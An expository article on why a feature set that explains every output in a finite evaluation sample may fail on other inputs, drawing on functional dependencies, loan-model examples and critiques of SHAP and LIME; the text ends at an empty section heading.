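# Determining features from a small sample: why a feature set that explains every observed output may fail on other inputs

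## What one table can show about its keys

People usually describe a machine-learning model's input as a list of features, such as an applicant's income or the length of a message. Those who study or audit models want to know which features matter, and the strongest answer is a small set of features whose values determine the output. The evidence for such an answer is usually a finite record of tested inputs and their outputs. A feature set can account for every output in that record and still fail on a new input.

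Database designers have faced the same difficulty since the 1970s, with columns in place of features, and much of their reasoning applies to models. They want to know whether some columns of a table determine the others, and how much they can learn about this from the table itself. They can use the table to disprove that the columns determine the others, but never to prove it.

### Columns that fix other columns

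Codd (1970), in *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks*, proposed that people treat stored data as relations. A relation is a table in a strict sense: a set of rows, no two of them identical, with one permitted value in every column. Codd also took it for granted that relations vary over time, as people insert, delete and alter rows. Suppose a university department keeps this one:

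| Teacher | Course | Textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Okafor | Data Structures | Book A |
| Okafor | Databases | Book B |
| Lind | Compilers | Book C |
| Reyes | Data Structures | Book A |

Book A is the only textbook that appears twice in the last column, and both times the course is Data Structures, so the textbook seems to determine the course. The teacher doesn't, since Okafor teaches two courses.

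A functional dependency is a rule of this kind. Written X → Y, where X and Y are sets of columns, it requires any two rows that agree on X to agree on Y as well. In symbols, a table satisfies X → Y if, for every two of its rows t₁ and t₂, t₁[X] = t₂[X] implies t₁[Y] = t₂[Y] (Kolahi, 2018, *Functional Dependency*). The teaching table satisfies Textbook → Course but violates Teacher → Course. The two Okafor rows are enough to prove the violation, because they have the same teacher but different courses.

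Lind could choose Book A for a new course on algorithms next term, since no department rule forbids it. Adding that row would violate Textbook → Course. The dependency held in the original four rows, but the designer wanted one that the department's rules guarantee.

Database theorists call a table a legal relation if it obeys all the rules declared for its subject. A dependency holds for the subject only if every legal relation satisfies it. A single pair of rows that violates the dependency in one legal table therefore refutes it, but a table with no such pair shows only that that table satisfies the dependency. Lecturers at the University of Washington tell their database students on a slide that we can check whether one allowable table violates a dependency, but cannot tell from it whether the dependency holds. *Database System Concepts* (Silberschatz, Korth and Sudarshan, 2021) gives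 the example of a table of instructors that satisfies name → ID by chance, presumably because no two instructors in it share a name yet.

Such accidents can also happen in tables where values repeat. A textbook chapter called *Functional Dependencies* has a ten-row airline schedule with columns for pilot, flight, date and departure time. Flights 116 and 412 both leave at 1:25 p.m., so departure time does not determine the flight. But flight 412 appears in only one row, and without that row the dependency holds. The remaining nine rows include seven pairs that share a departure time, and both rows in each pair have the same flight, so someone who saw only those nine rows would have real evidence that departure time determines the flight, even though it does not.

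People know some dependencies for certain, but they know them from something other than the rows. *RelShap* (2026), a paper on explaining models trained on relational data, describes a database query that groups payments by applicant and returns exactly one row for each. Applicant number → total amount holds in every table the query could return, because of how the query works. The paper also describes a table in which everyone of the same age has the same life stage, such as "middle" at 35 and "older" at 63. Software can discover age → life stage from this table without a designer declaring it, but the rows establish the dependency only for the ages and people in them. Whether it holds in next year's data depends on how somebody assigns life stages.

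A key is a minimal set of columns whose values identify a single row and so functionally determine every other column. A set that does this, whether or not it is minimal, is a superkey. People use keys to find, change and delete records, so a false key does practical damage. The chapter *Relations and Relation Schemes* gives an example of five flights, no two of which have the same origin and destination. In that table, the columns FROM and TO form a key. But an airline could run two flights a day between the same cities, so the key has to be FROM, TO and DEPARTS together. The flight number is also a key, because the airline gives each flight its own. A key must hold for all permissible data, and the chapter concludes that "what is and is not a key is ultimately a semantic question".

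### Turning a set of evaluated inputs into a table

An evaluation sample is the finite set of inputs for which a model's outputs have been recorded. We can write it as a table with one row per input, a column for each feature, and a last column for the output. A set of features explains the output in this sample exactly when there is a functional dependency from those feature columns to the output column.

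As with the teaching table, people want to make a claim that also covers inputs outside the rows. A claim's input space is the set of all inputs it is meant to cover. A set of features is a determining set if any two inputs in the input space with the same values on those features get the same output. In symbols, S is a determining set for a model f if, for all inputs x and z in the space, x_S = z_S implies f(x) = f(z), where x_S means the values of x on the features in S. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) calls this a global sufficient reason, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) uses the same term.

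An agreeing pair is a pair of inputs with the same values on the feature set under test. A violating pair is an agreeing pair with different outputs. One violating pair is enough to show that the feature set is not determining.

For a model that always gives the same output to the same input, there is a tidy way to picture the whole problem. Imagine the complete table, with a row for every input in the input space. Every evaluation sample is some selection of its rows. A feature set is determining if the complete table satisfies the dependency, and in that case every sample satisfies it too, since a sample has no pairs that the complete table lacks. So the test on a sample never rejects a true determining set. All its errors go the other way. Adding rows can only add pairs, which means that a larger sample can knock out candidates and can never bring one back. (A database has no such complete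 table waiting in the background. The department's future teaching plans do not exist yet.)

A key of the sample determines every column, but an explanation only needs to determine the output column. A column of applicant numbers is a key by itself, so it "explains" every output in the sample, yet it is worthless as an explanation. *RelShap* notes that people typically drop identifiers before training a model because these carry no predictive signal. *Relative Keys* (An and Cao, 2024) applies the database idea directly to feature explanation. Its explanations hold relative to a context, and its method computes them without access to the model.

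### Four loan applicants

A small example shows how badly a sample can mislead. A bank's model decides on loans from three features, each 0 or 1. D is 1 if the applicant has defaulted before, I is 1 if the applicant has a high income, and U is 1 if the application comes from an urban branch. The model refuses exactly when D = 1 and I = 0. It ignores U. An analyst who does not know this rule has the following sample:

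| D | I | U | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | refused |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | accepted |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | accepted |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | accepted |

U is the only single feature that explains all four outputs. The model refused the one applicant from an urban branch and gave the three others loans, so the sample satisfies U → Output, with three agreeing pairs and no violating pair. Feature D fails because the first and last applicants both have D = 1, but the model refused one and accepted the other. Feature I fails in the same way on the first and third applicants. The empty set also fails because both outputs occur in the sample, so U is the smallest feature set that explains the outputs.

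The analyst might now report that the bank's model discriminates against urban branches. That report would be entirely false. Three binary features allow eight inputs, and these are the four that the analyst has not seen:

| D | I | U | Model's output | Output if U decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | accepted | refused |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | accepted | refused |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | accepted | refused |
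| 1 | 0 | 0 | refused | accepted |

Each input outside the sample forms a violating pair with some row in the sample. The analyst's rule is right on every input in the sample and wrong on all the others. Across all eight inputs, the model refuses one in four urban applicants and one in four non-urban applicants, so the branch carries no information about the decision.

The true determining set is {D, I}, and the sample satisfies that dependency too. However, the four rows have four different combinations of D and I, so the test has no agreeing pair to compare. Measured by agreeing pairs, the wrong answer therefore has more support than the right one. In database terms, {D, I} is a key of this small table. It is not a key of the complete table, where two inputs share each combination and only all three features together identify a row.

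Sixteen different models would have produced exactly this sample, because each of the four unseen inputs could have had either output. U is a determining set for exactly one of them, the model that refuses whenever U = 1, and {D, I} is a determining set for exactly one other, the bank's actual model. The four rows give no reason to favour either model. An analyst who prefers short explanations will choose U, the only feature that the bank's model never uses. That preference is widespread; Bassan and colleagues describe it as a common notion in the literature that smaller sufficient sets are more meaningful.

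Somebody picked the four rows in this example to make U look good. How often a random sample would do the same depends on its size. Still, people who build explanation methods do worry about this problem. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, point out that when inputs have many features, a dataset covers only a negligible fraction of the possible inputs. An explanation fitted to so few inputs may miss the true logic of the model, especially where features interact. D and I interact in the bank's model because a past default matters only for applicants without a high income.

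The analyst could have worked out one thing from the four rows alone. Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has only one minimal determining set when every combination of feature values is a possible input. Suppose A and B are both determining sets, and take any two inputs x and z that agree on the features A and B share. Build a hybrid input that copies x on the features in A and z on the rest. The hybrid agrees with x on A, so it gets the same output as x. It also agrees with z on B, because it copies z outside A, and x and z agree on the shared features. So it gets the same output as z too. Therefore x and z have the same output, which means the shared features alone are enough to determine it.

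In the sample, {U} and {D, I} both pass, and they have no feature in common. If both were determining sets, the empty set would be one too, and the model would treat everybody alike. It does not, so at least one of the two is wrong. We cannot tell which from the sample because it lacks the input that would decide the matter. That input is 0, 1, 1, a hybrid with the first applicant's branch and the second applicant's default record and income. The argument also holds only if the hybrid is a possible input, and in many applications rules exclude some combinations.

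### Explaining one decision

Many explanations concern a single decision, and they need separate treatment because people easily go from "this feature explains that refusal" to "this feature decides refusals". A locally sufficient set, also called an abductive explanation or sufficient reason, is a set of feature values from one input such that every input sharing those values gets the same output. Some definitions also require that no smaller part of the set suffices. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) includes this requirement because, without it, the list of all the input's features would trivially qualify.

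In the bank's model, D = 0 is a locally sufficient set for the third applicant, because the model accepts everyone without a past default. For the second applicant, D = 0 and I = 1 are each sufficient alone, so one decision can have several minimal explanations. For the refused applicant, D = 1 and I = 0 are sufficient only together. D is not a determining set, because applicants with D = 1 get different outputs. Bassan and colleagues state that a set of features is determining if it is locally sufficient for every input. Koriche and Bounia describe another loan model, in which income may be enough to predict one applicant's refusal, while decisions across all applicants depend on income and debt together.

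An explanation of a single decision can also hold on a sample but fail on other inputs. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, use a model with two binary features that outputs 1 when the features differ and 0 when they match. Suppose the sample contains only the inputs (0, 0), with output 0, and (0, 1), with output 1. Within this sample, the value 0 on the second feature is enough to explain the first output. That explanation fails once the sample includes (1, 0), which has the same second value but output 1. Across all four possible inputs, only the two values together explain the first output. Amgoud and colleagues show that a method that collects every explanation valid on a sample will find all those valid on every input, whatever the sample, but may also include some that are valid only on the sample.

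Those extra explanations can contradict one another. In the loan sample, U = 1 suffices for the refusal in the first row, and D = 0 suffices for the acceptance in the third. An urban applicant with a low income and no past default satisfies both conditions, but a model cannot output both decisions for the same applicant.

Much of what people call explanation is feature attribution, which does not claim that a set of features determines the output. A feature attribution gives each feature a score meant to express how much it contributed to an output. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) defines the version for databases as a function that maps each column to a real number, the column's estimated contribution to the model's prediction. Such scores can be useful, but they imply nothing about any particular pair of inputs, so a violating pair cannot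 refute them. The claim that the two highest-scoring features determine the output is a new one and needs its own test.

### Where models differ from databases

The comparison with keys is close enough to show the analyst's mistake. It is less clear whether the same objection applies to everyone who reasons from a sample, because models differ from databases in two ways, one that strengthens the objection and one that weakens it.

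Someone with query access to a model can choose any input and see the output, instead of waiting for the next row in a table of past records. With that access, the analyst could have changed the refused applicant's branch from urban to non-urban and run the model again. The output would have been another refusal, and that single query would have ruled out U, because the new record would have formed a violating pair with each of the three accepted applicants.

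However, the test by agreeing pairs needs values that recur, as flights and textbooks do. An exact income may not recur, and a long message almost never does. If we replace I in the loan sample with each applicant's income to the cent, every row will very likely have a different value. Income alone would then account for every output in the sample, whatever the model does with it, because there would be no two rows with the same income to compare.

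## Stating the claim: which output, which inputs, how exact

After looking at four rows, the loan analyst might write that the branch explains the refusals. Nobody can test that claim as written. It could be about one refused applicant or all applicants, and about the bank's decision or a risk score behind it. "Applicants" could mean the people who actually come to the bank or every combination of values that the software accepts. The analyst also hasn't said whether a few exceptions would make the claim false. Until the analyst settles these points, nobody can tell whether a counterexample refutes the claim.

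A testable version of the claim is that the model makes the same decision for any two of the eight inputs with the same value of U. One pair with the same value of U but different decisions would refute it. A claim about one applicant concerns a locally sufficient set, while a claim about all applicants concerns a determining set. The other choices take more work, especially choosing which inputs the claim covers.

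### One output for each input

Suppose the bank's model first computes a risk score and refuses anyone above 0.5. It gives 0.8 to applicants with a past default and a low income and 0.2 to everyone else, then adds 0.01 for an urban branch. D and I still determine the decision, but not the score. Any set that determines the score also determines the decision, so the claim about scores is stronger.

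Requiring exactly equal outputs is often too strong, because nearly every feature changes a score in some distant decimal place. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, count two outputs as similar if the class is the same or, for numerical outputs, if they differ by at most a chosen margin δ. With a margin, it matters which outputs we compare, because two applicants' scores can each lie within δ of the score we are explaining and still be 2δ apart. An explanation of that one decision allows a gap this large, but a determining set with margin δ does not.

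Almost any change to a prompt changes some word of the generated reply, so people tend to make claims about a property of the reply, such as whether the model refused or which option it picked. The rule for labelling the replies then becomes part of the function that the claim is about. If a second model does the labelling, its mistakes can create false violating pairs or hide real ones.

Many language models also pick each next word at random, using probabilities that they compute. The same prompt can then produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. Those two runs agree on every feature, so they form a violating pair, and even the full list of features fails to be a determining set. We can avoid this by fixing the randomness, either by always taking the most probable word or by holding the random seed constant. Alternatively, we can make the claim about the output distribution,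 so that if x and z agree on S, the model gives each possible output the same probability on x as on z. The two claims are not equivalent, because a model might refuse each of two prompts 30% of the time, yet under one seed refuse the first and answer the second. A single pair of differing replies does not refute the distribution claim, so the tester has to run each prompt many times and compare frequencies.

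The last of these choices is whether to permit exceptions. A failure rate only makes sense relative to a distribution of inputs, and a low rate can be easy to reach. If 1% of applicants have a past default, the bank accepts at least 99% of applicants. The empty set of features then "explains" its decisions with a failure rate of at most 1%.

The anchors method makes the permitted rate explicit. It explains a classification by a rule, such as an income above 40,000 and no past default, and reports the rule's precision, which is the probability that an input satisfying the rule gets the same label. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down the predictions that the model could make on some finite random sample. They found that, for decision trees of unlimited depth, an anchor is informative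 if its precision is 1, but not if it is any lower, because a deep enough tree can give the sampled points any labels and still reach the required precision through its labels for other inputs. Because this result concerns which predictions are possible rather than how likely they are, someone who knows that a rule has a precision of 0.99 can still reasonably expect the next random applicant who satisfies it to get the same label, but cannot be certain about any particular applicant.

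### Inputs that cannot occur

A database can reject a row that breaks the rules its designer declared. A model usually has no such rules, so it will return a loan decision for a four-year-old with thirty years of employment. Anyone making a claim about the model therefore has to specify which inputs the claim covers, because that choice can change whether the claim is true.

Suppose the bank's urban branches handle exactly the applicants with D = 1 and I = 0, and non-urban branches handle everyone else. Only four of the eight inputs are then possible, and the analyst's sample contains all four. U → Output therefore holds for every possible input, so U is a determining set and the analyst's claim is true.

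{D, I} is also a determining set. The earlier proof that a model has only one minimal determining set no longer applies, because it relied on the hybrid input 0, 1, 1, which no applicant has any more.

The model has not changed and still ignores U. Which determining set is more useful depends on the purpose. A regulator can use U to find out whether urban branches ever grant loans. An engineer who has to predict what will happen when the bank reorganises its branches needs {D, I}, because the reorganisation will break the link between U and the other two features.

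In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish several meanings of "irrelevant feature". A feature is functionally irrelevant if the prediction function does not depend on it anywhere, including on combinations of values that never occur. It is conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. In one example, two features are always equal and the function is ½x₁ + ½x₂. Each feature is conditionally irrelevant, and each alone determines the output on every input that occurs. Yet the function uses both, since it gives 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (2, 0). The bank's model ignores its redundant feature, while this function uses two redundant features equally, and a table of real inputs cannot show which of these a model does.

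Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, examine how impossible inputs affect explanations of single decisions. They start from the usual abductive explanation, a set of feature values such that every input containing them gets the same class. Earlier researchers added constraints by changing "every input" to "every input that satisfies the constraints". The new condition covers fewer inputs, so some explanations that fail the original condition meet the new one.

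Some of these are superfluous, as a model with two binary features shows. It outputs 1 exactly when f₁ = 0 and ignores f₂. A constraint rules out the third of the four inputs:

| f₁ | f₂ | Output | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

Without the constraint, the only explanation of the first decision is f₁ = 0. Adding the constraint makes f₂ = 0 an explanation too, because the first input is then the only possible one with f₂ = 0. Cooper and Amgoud accept that this second explanation is logically correct but call it superfluous, since it works only because it forces f₁ = 0.

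There can be very many of these extra explanations. In another of their examples, the model outputs the value of its last feature, and a constraint sets that feature to 1 exactly when at least half of the others are 1. With 21 features, all equal to 1, any ten of the first twenty are enough to explain the output. This gives 184,756 explanations in addition to the obvious one, which is the last feature itself.

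Their remedy is to compare the coverage of explanations, where an explanation's coverage is the set of possible inputs that contain it. They reject an explanation if another valid one covers all the same inputs and at least one more. In the two-feature model, f₁ = 0 covers the first two inputs and f₂ = 0 covers only the first, so they reject f₂ = 0. In the 21-feature model, only the last feature remains. If several explanations have the same coverage, they keep one as a representative. Comparing coverage makes the computation harder.

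The explanation that covers the most inputs need not be the one the model uses. In the bank with specialised branches, D = 0 explains the acceptance of the applicant 0, 0, 0 and covers two possible applicants. U = 0 also explains it and covers all three accepted applicants, so the remedy discards D = 0, which is the basis of the model's decision, and keeps U = 0, a feature the model does not use. For the refused applicant, U = 1 and the pair D = 1, I = 0 cover the same single input, so the remedy may keep either. The remedy removes the superfluous explanation in Cooper and Amgoud's example but selects a superfluous one here. The list of possible inputs could not have prevented this, because every model that agrees with the bank's on those four inputs has the same explanations with the same coverage.

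### How SHAP and LIME produce scores

Analysts often arrive at a set of features by way of attribution scores, and the best-known tool for these is SHAP. It adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players, by treating the features as players and the prediction as the payout. The calculation needs a value function v(S), which stands for the model's average prediction when only the features in S are known. Starting from no known features, we reveal the features of the input one at a time and record how much each changes the average. A feature's score is its mean change over all possible orders. With d features, the score of feature j is

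φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j. The scores add up to the model's prediction on this input minus its average prediction.

A model usually cannot run with features missing, so SHAP has to fill them in from background data, typically the training set. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the main options. The interventional version takes the missing values from the background regardless of the known ones. The conditional version averages only over inputs that share the known values. These two versions agree only when the features are independent. A third option takes all the missing values from a single reference input.

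In the bank with specialised branches they disagree completely. Take the refused applicant, write refusal as 1, and use the four possible applicants as equally weighted background data:

| Known features | v, interventional | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| D | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| I | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| U | 1/4 | 1 |
| D, I | 1 | 1 |
| D, U | 1/2 | 1 |
| I, U | 1/2 | 1 |
| D, I, U | 1 | 1 |

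The interventional scores are 3/8 for D, 3/8 for I and 0 for U. The conditional scores are 1/6 for D, 1/6 for I and 5/12 for U, which puts U first. Both sets add up to 3/4, as they should. Computing the interventional scores requires running the model on applicants who cannot exist, such as a non-urban one with a past default and a low income. The conditional scores use only possible applicants, and as a result they give credit to U, which the model never uses.

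The interventional scores look better here, but they depend on what the model does with impossible applicants. A model that refuses whenever U = 1 makes the same decision as the bank's model for every real applicant, but its interventional scores are 0, 0 and 3/4. Günther and colleagues prove a related result for data that lie only on the diagonal of a square. For a class of functions on a grid, interventional SHAP scores then give no information about the predictions on real data, because a designer can get the desired scores by adjusting the function off the diagonal.

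LIME, another popular tool, makes many altered copies of an input and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and reports the coefficients as scores. For tabular data, the usual version draws each feature's new value separately, using averages, spreads and frequencies from the training data, so it too can produce impossible applicants. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions like these, and they want researchers to report the assumptions along with the scores.

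### Why the top features need not determine the output

Even carefully computed SHAP scores do not establish that the top three features determine a decision. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that in a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP score is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. An applicant with an exactly average income therefore gets a score of zero for income, however large the coefficient is, even though raising that income would change the prediction.

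High scores are also unreliable evidence that a model uses a feature. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that under one common value function, a feature scores zero only if it is independent of the target and of all the other features. An irrelevant feature that correlates with a relevant one therefore gets a positive score. Rankings also depend on how people record the data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that grouping a feature's values into specially chosen buckets can change its rank. Even with good scores, we can't tell from them how many of the top-ranked features to keep. In the bank's model, D and I each score 3/8, and neither alone is enough for the refusal.

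Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem extends beyond isolated cases for any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Both properties hold for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's rate of change along a path from a reference input.

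A model that uses only income illustrates the proof. An applicant earns 30,000, and the model gives a score of 0.5 to everyone earning between 25,000 and 35,000. Half of the background applicants fall in that range and the other half earn over 40,000. Completeness requires the attribution for income to equal the applicant's score minus the average prediction. If the model also gives the high earners 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 0. If it gives them 0.9, the average is 0.7 and the attribution is −0.2. If it gives them 0.1, the average is 0.3 and the attribution is +0.2. All three models are identical and flat near the applicant. A model that rises steeply around 30,000 can also have an attribution of 0, as long as its predictions for high earners make the average equal the applicant's score.

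The general theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must take a continuous range of values around the input, with some of the background data outside the neighbourhood of interest. Second, the class of possible models must include models that join any local behaviour the user wants to test for to a couple of linear pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition. Suppose a user relies on the scores to test one hypothesis about the model's local behaviour against another, for example that it is flat against that it is rising. Specificity is the worst-case probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of correctly rejecting it. Under the theorem, they add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

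Calling the top few features sufficient means claiming that the output does not respond to the rest. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure. The theorem rules out that inference unless the researchers know more about the model.

A worst-case theorem might have little to do with the models people train, so they also ran experiments. For each dataset they trained ten networks and tested 20 inputs, checking whether the scores could be used to predict which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. LIME and plain gradients, which the theorem does not cover, could do better on simple tables, but no method did better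 on images. For a specific question about a model, they recommend evaluating the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes scoring groups of features together, calls the theorem unsurprising because a linear summary cannot capture a highly non-linear model. That seems unfair, because the income example needs only a few linear pieces. The paper's own theorem is arguably more worrying, since it shows attribution failing on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, under collinearity, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The core argument is four lines long and relies on the existence of equally good models that use different features.

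Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees with a known depth limit. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so once a sample accounts for all of them, no leaves are left that could change the scores. Someone who knows that the bank uses a shallow tree can therefore learn something from its SHAP scores. They can learn much less from the scores of a large neural network with no such limit.

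### When the irrelevant feature gets the higher score

A group of researchers around Joao Marques-Silva has attacked SHAP from another direction. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation of that decision, and irrelevant otherwise. They then look for models in which the SHAP scores disagree with this. Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two binary features:

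| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input (1, 1) has output 1, and x₁ = 1 guarantees that output whatever the value of x₂. The average output over all four inputs is 3/4. If we reveal x₁ first, the average rises by 1/4 to 1. If we reveal x₂ first, the average rises to 5/4, and revealing x₁ then lowers it by 1/4. The two changes from x₁ cancel, so x₁ gets a score of 0. Since x₂ gets a score of 1/4, a reader who kept only the top-scoring feature would keep x₂ and discard x₁, the feature that guarantees the output.

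Similar cases exist for larger models. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with four features in which the feature with the largest absolute score is irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur for Boolean functions with any number of variables, but leaves open how common they are. Létoffé and colleagues built a continuous model whose features are also misranked, in response to the complaint that all these models jump abruptly between values.

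One defence of SHAP is that its scores and logical relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers this defence but finds no meaning for such scores that would not mislead people. That goes too far. In the table above, x₂ decides the output whenever x₁ = 0, and its score of 1/4 correctly measures how much it shifts the average prediction while x₁ may still be unknown. Both features also belong to the model's only determining set, so x₂ is irrelevant to this decision but not to the model. The paper is right, however, that the scores can mislead people in practice. People read a score of 0 as "this feature did not matter here", but x₁ scored 0 and was the only feature that mattered.

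Some researchers also defend SHAP by pointing to its use in leading journals and to the more than 34,000 citations its original paper had received by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues, who quote this defence, answer that "rigor cannot be established by popularity" and want scientists to reassess the main conclusions that rest on SHAP.

The same group no longer rejects Shapley values altogether. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) blame the value function instead. They replace the average prediction with a v(S) that is 1 if the input's values on S are locally sufficient and 0 if they are not. For the input (1, 1) above, x₁ now scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. Under this value function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé et al., 2025) describes changes to existing SHAP software that remove some of the known faults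 with almost no loss of speed.

A tool called nuSHAP estimates the corrected scores. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, measuring the overlap between the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. They report essentially no correlation, but their average overlap ranges from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to zero on handwritten digits, where each of several hundred pixels is a feature. Low overlap shows only that the two tools disagree, so the case for nuSHAP's ranking has to come from its definition.

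Even the corrected scores depend on which inputs are considered. If all eight inputs are possible, the scores for the refused loan applicant are 1/2 each for D and I and 0 for U, as one would hope. But for complex models, nuSHAP cannot check every input, so it tests sufficiency on a sample. On the analyst's four rows, U = 1 passes that test by itself, and the corrected scores are 1/6 for D, 1/6 for I and 2/3 for U.

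## Testing the claim on the sample in hand

To check whether a feature set explains a table of inputs and outputs, we can group the rows that have the same values on every feature in the set. If any group contains two different outputs, the set is not a determining set, and two rows from that group with different outputs form a violating pair that proves it. If every group has only one output, the set explains the table.

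*Dependency Inference* (Mannila and Räihä, 1987) describes two ways to run this test on a database table. A program can compare every row with every other, which takes 499,500 comparisons for a table of 1,000 rows. It can instead sort the rows by the columns in question, which puts the rows of each group next to one another, so that a single pass finds any mixed group.

The loan sample gives these results:

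| Feature set | Groups | Mixed groups | Agreeing pairs | Violating pairs | Rows minus groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| I | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| U | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D, U | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D, I | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column subtracts the number of groups from the number of rows, which counts the rows that could have had a different output from the first row in their group. The number of agreeing pairs would overstate the evidence. A group of 100 rows contains 4,950 agreeing pairs, but only 99 rows could have differed from the first.

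Passing the test is not evidence for a feature set that could not have failed it. {D, I} puts each of the four applicants in a separate group, so it would have passed with any of the sixteen possible sets of outputs. U would have passed with only four of them. An analyst who reports that a set "explains every output" should therefore also report how many rows could have contradicted it. With exact incomes or long messages, that number is nearly always zero.

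### Which features a sample can prove necessary

Mannila and Räihä also worked from the rows back to the feature sets. If two rows have different outputs, a determining set must contain at least one feature on which they differ, because otherwise they would be a violating pair. In the loan sample, the refused applicant differs from the three accepted ones on {D, I, U}, {D, U} and {I, U}. A feature set passes exactly when it contains at least one feature from each of these lists. The minimal sets that do so are {U} and {D, I}, the same two explanations as before.

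Suppose the bank now supplies a fifth record, of a refused applicant with D = 1, I = 0 and U = 0. This applicant differs from the third only in D and from the fourth only in I, and both of those applicants were accepted. Every determining set must therefore contain both D and I, regardless of any further data, so U alone is no longer a candidate.

The analyst still can't tell whether D and I are enough. Three of the eight inputs are untested, so eight models fit the five observed rows, and seven of them also use U. A sample can prove that a feature matters, but the analyst would need the outputs for all eight inputs to prove that U doesn't.

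Even the first kind of proof requires the feature to vary. If every applicant in the sample had a past default, no two rows would differ in D, and feature I alone would account for every output. Adding a million more such applicants would not show that D is half of the bank's rule. Similarly, someone who tests a language model only on English prompts cannot learn whether the language of the prompt affects the answer.

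*Approximate Discovery of Functional Dependencies for Large Datasets* (Bleifuß, Bülow and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that sets constant columns aside at the start, because a constant column can never be part of a minimal set that determines another column. This is correct for describing one table, but a model may still use the features in those columns.

### How the list of survivors changes

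The surviving sets always include every true determining set. Any set that contains a surviving set also survives, so most programs print only the minimal ones. This shorter list may omit a true determining set.

Suppose the bank's model had refused applicants with D = 1 and U = 1. It would have produced the same four outputs, but its only minimal determining set over all inputs would be {D, U}. That set passes the test on the sample but is not minimal there, because {U} passes alone. The printed list would therefore contain {U} and {D, I}, which are both wrong, and omit {D, U}.

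Bleifuß and colleagues use a table that shows the same effect:

| Row | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The full table's minimal dependencies are C → A and AB → C. Without the second row, they are C → A, A → C, B → A and B → C. The last three are false in the full table, and AB → C is no longer minimal because A and B each seem to determine C on their own.

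In real tables the lists can be very long. One table that Bleifuß and colleagues tested has 1,000 rows and 63 columns, and it satisfies 178,152 minimal dependencies, an average of about 2,800 for each column on the right-hand side. If one of those columns were a model's output, an analyst could expect thousands of rival explanations that fit every row. The number of columns matters more here than the number of rows. Another table, with 20,000 rows but only 17 columns, has 61 minimal dependencies.

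The length of the list is also a poor guide to progress. As Bleifuß and colleagues added rows to a protein table with 30 columns, the number of minimal dependencies stayed between 3,684 and 8,069. Each new violation can rule out a small set and leave several larger ones in its place.

Mannila and Räihä proved that the list can be exponentially long even when a table has only about as many rows as columns. They expected this to be rare in practice, because such a table would need either many different keys or a very untidy design. Both are normal in an evaluation sample. When every input has dozens of features, many small combinations of them distinguish every row from the others.

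It is also hard to know when to stop looking for violations. To save time, the program of Bleifuß and colleagues compares only some pairs of rows, in rounds, and can stop after a round that finds no new violation. On average this worked well, and in one series of runs 93.4% of the reported dependencies held in the table. But in one run on a ten-column version of the 1,000-row table, only 30% did, because the program stopped after one round without a new violation, even though it had all the rows.

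### Consistent explanations of single decisions

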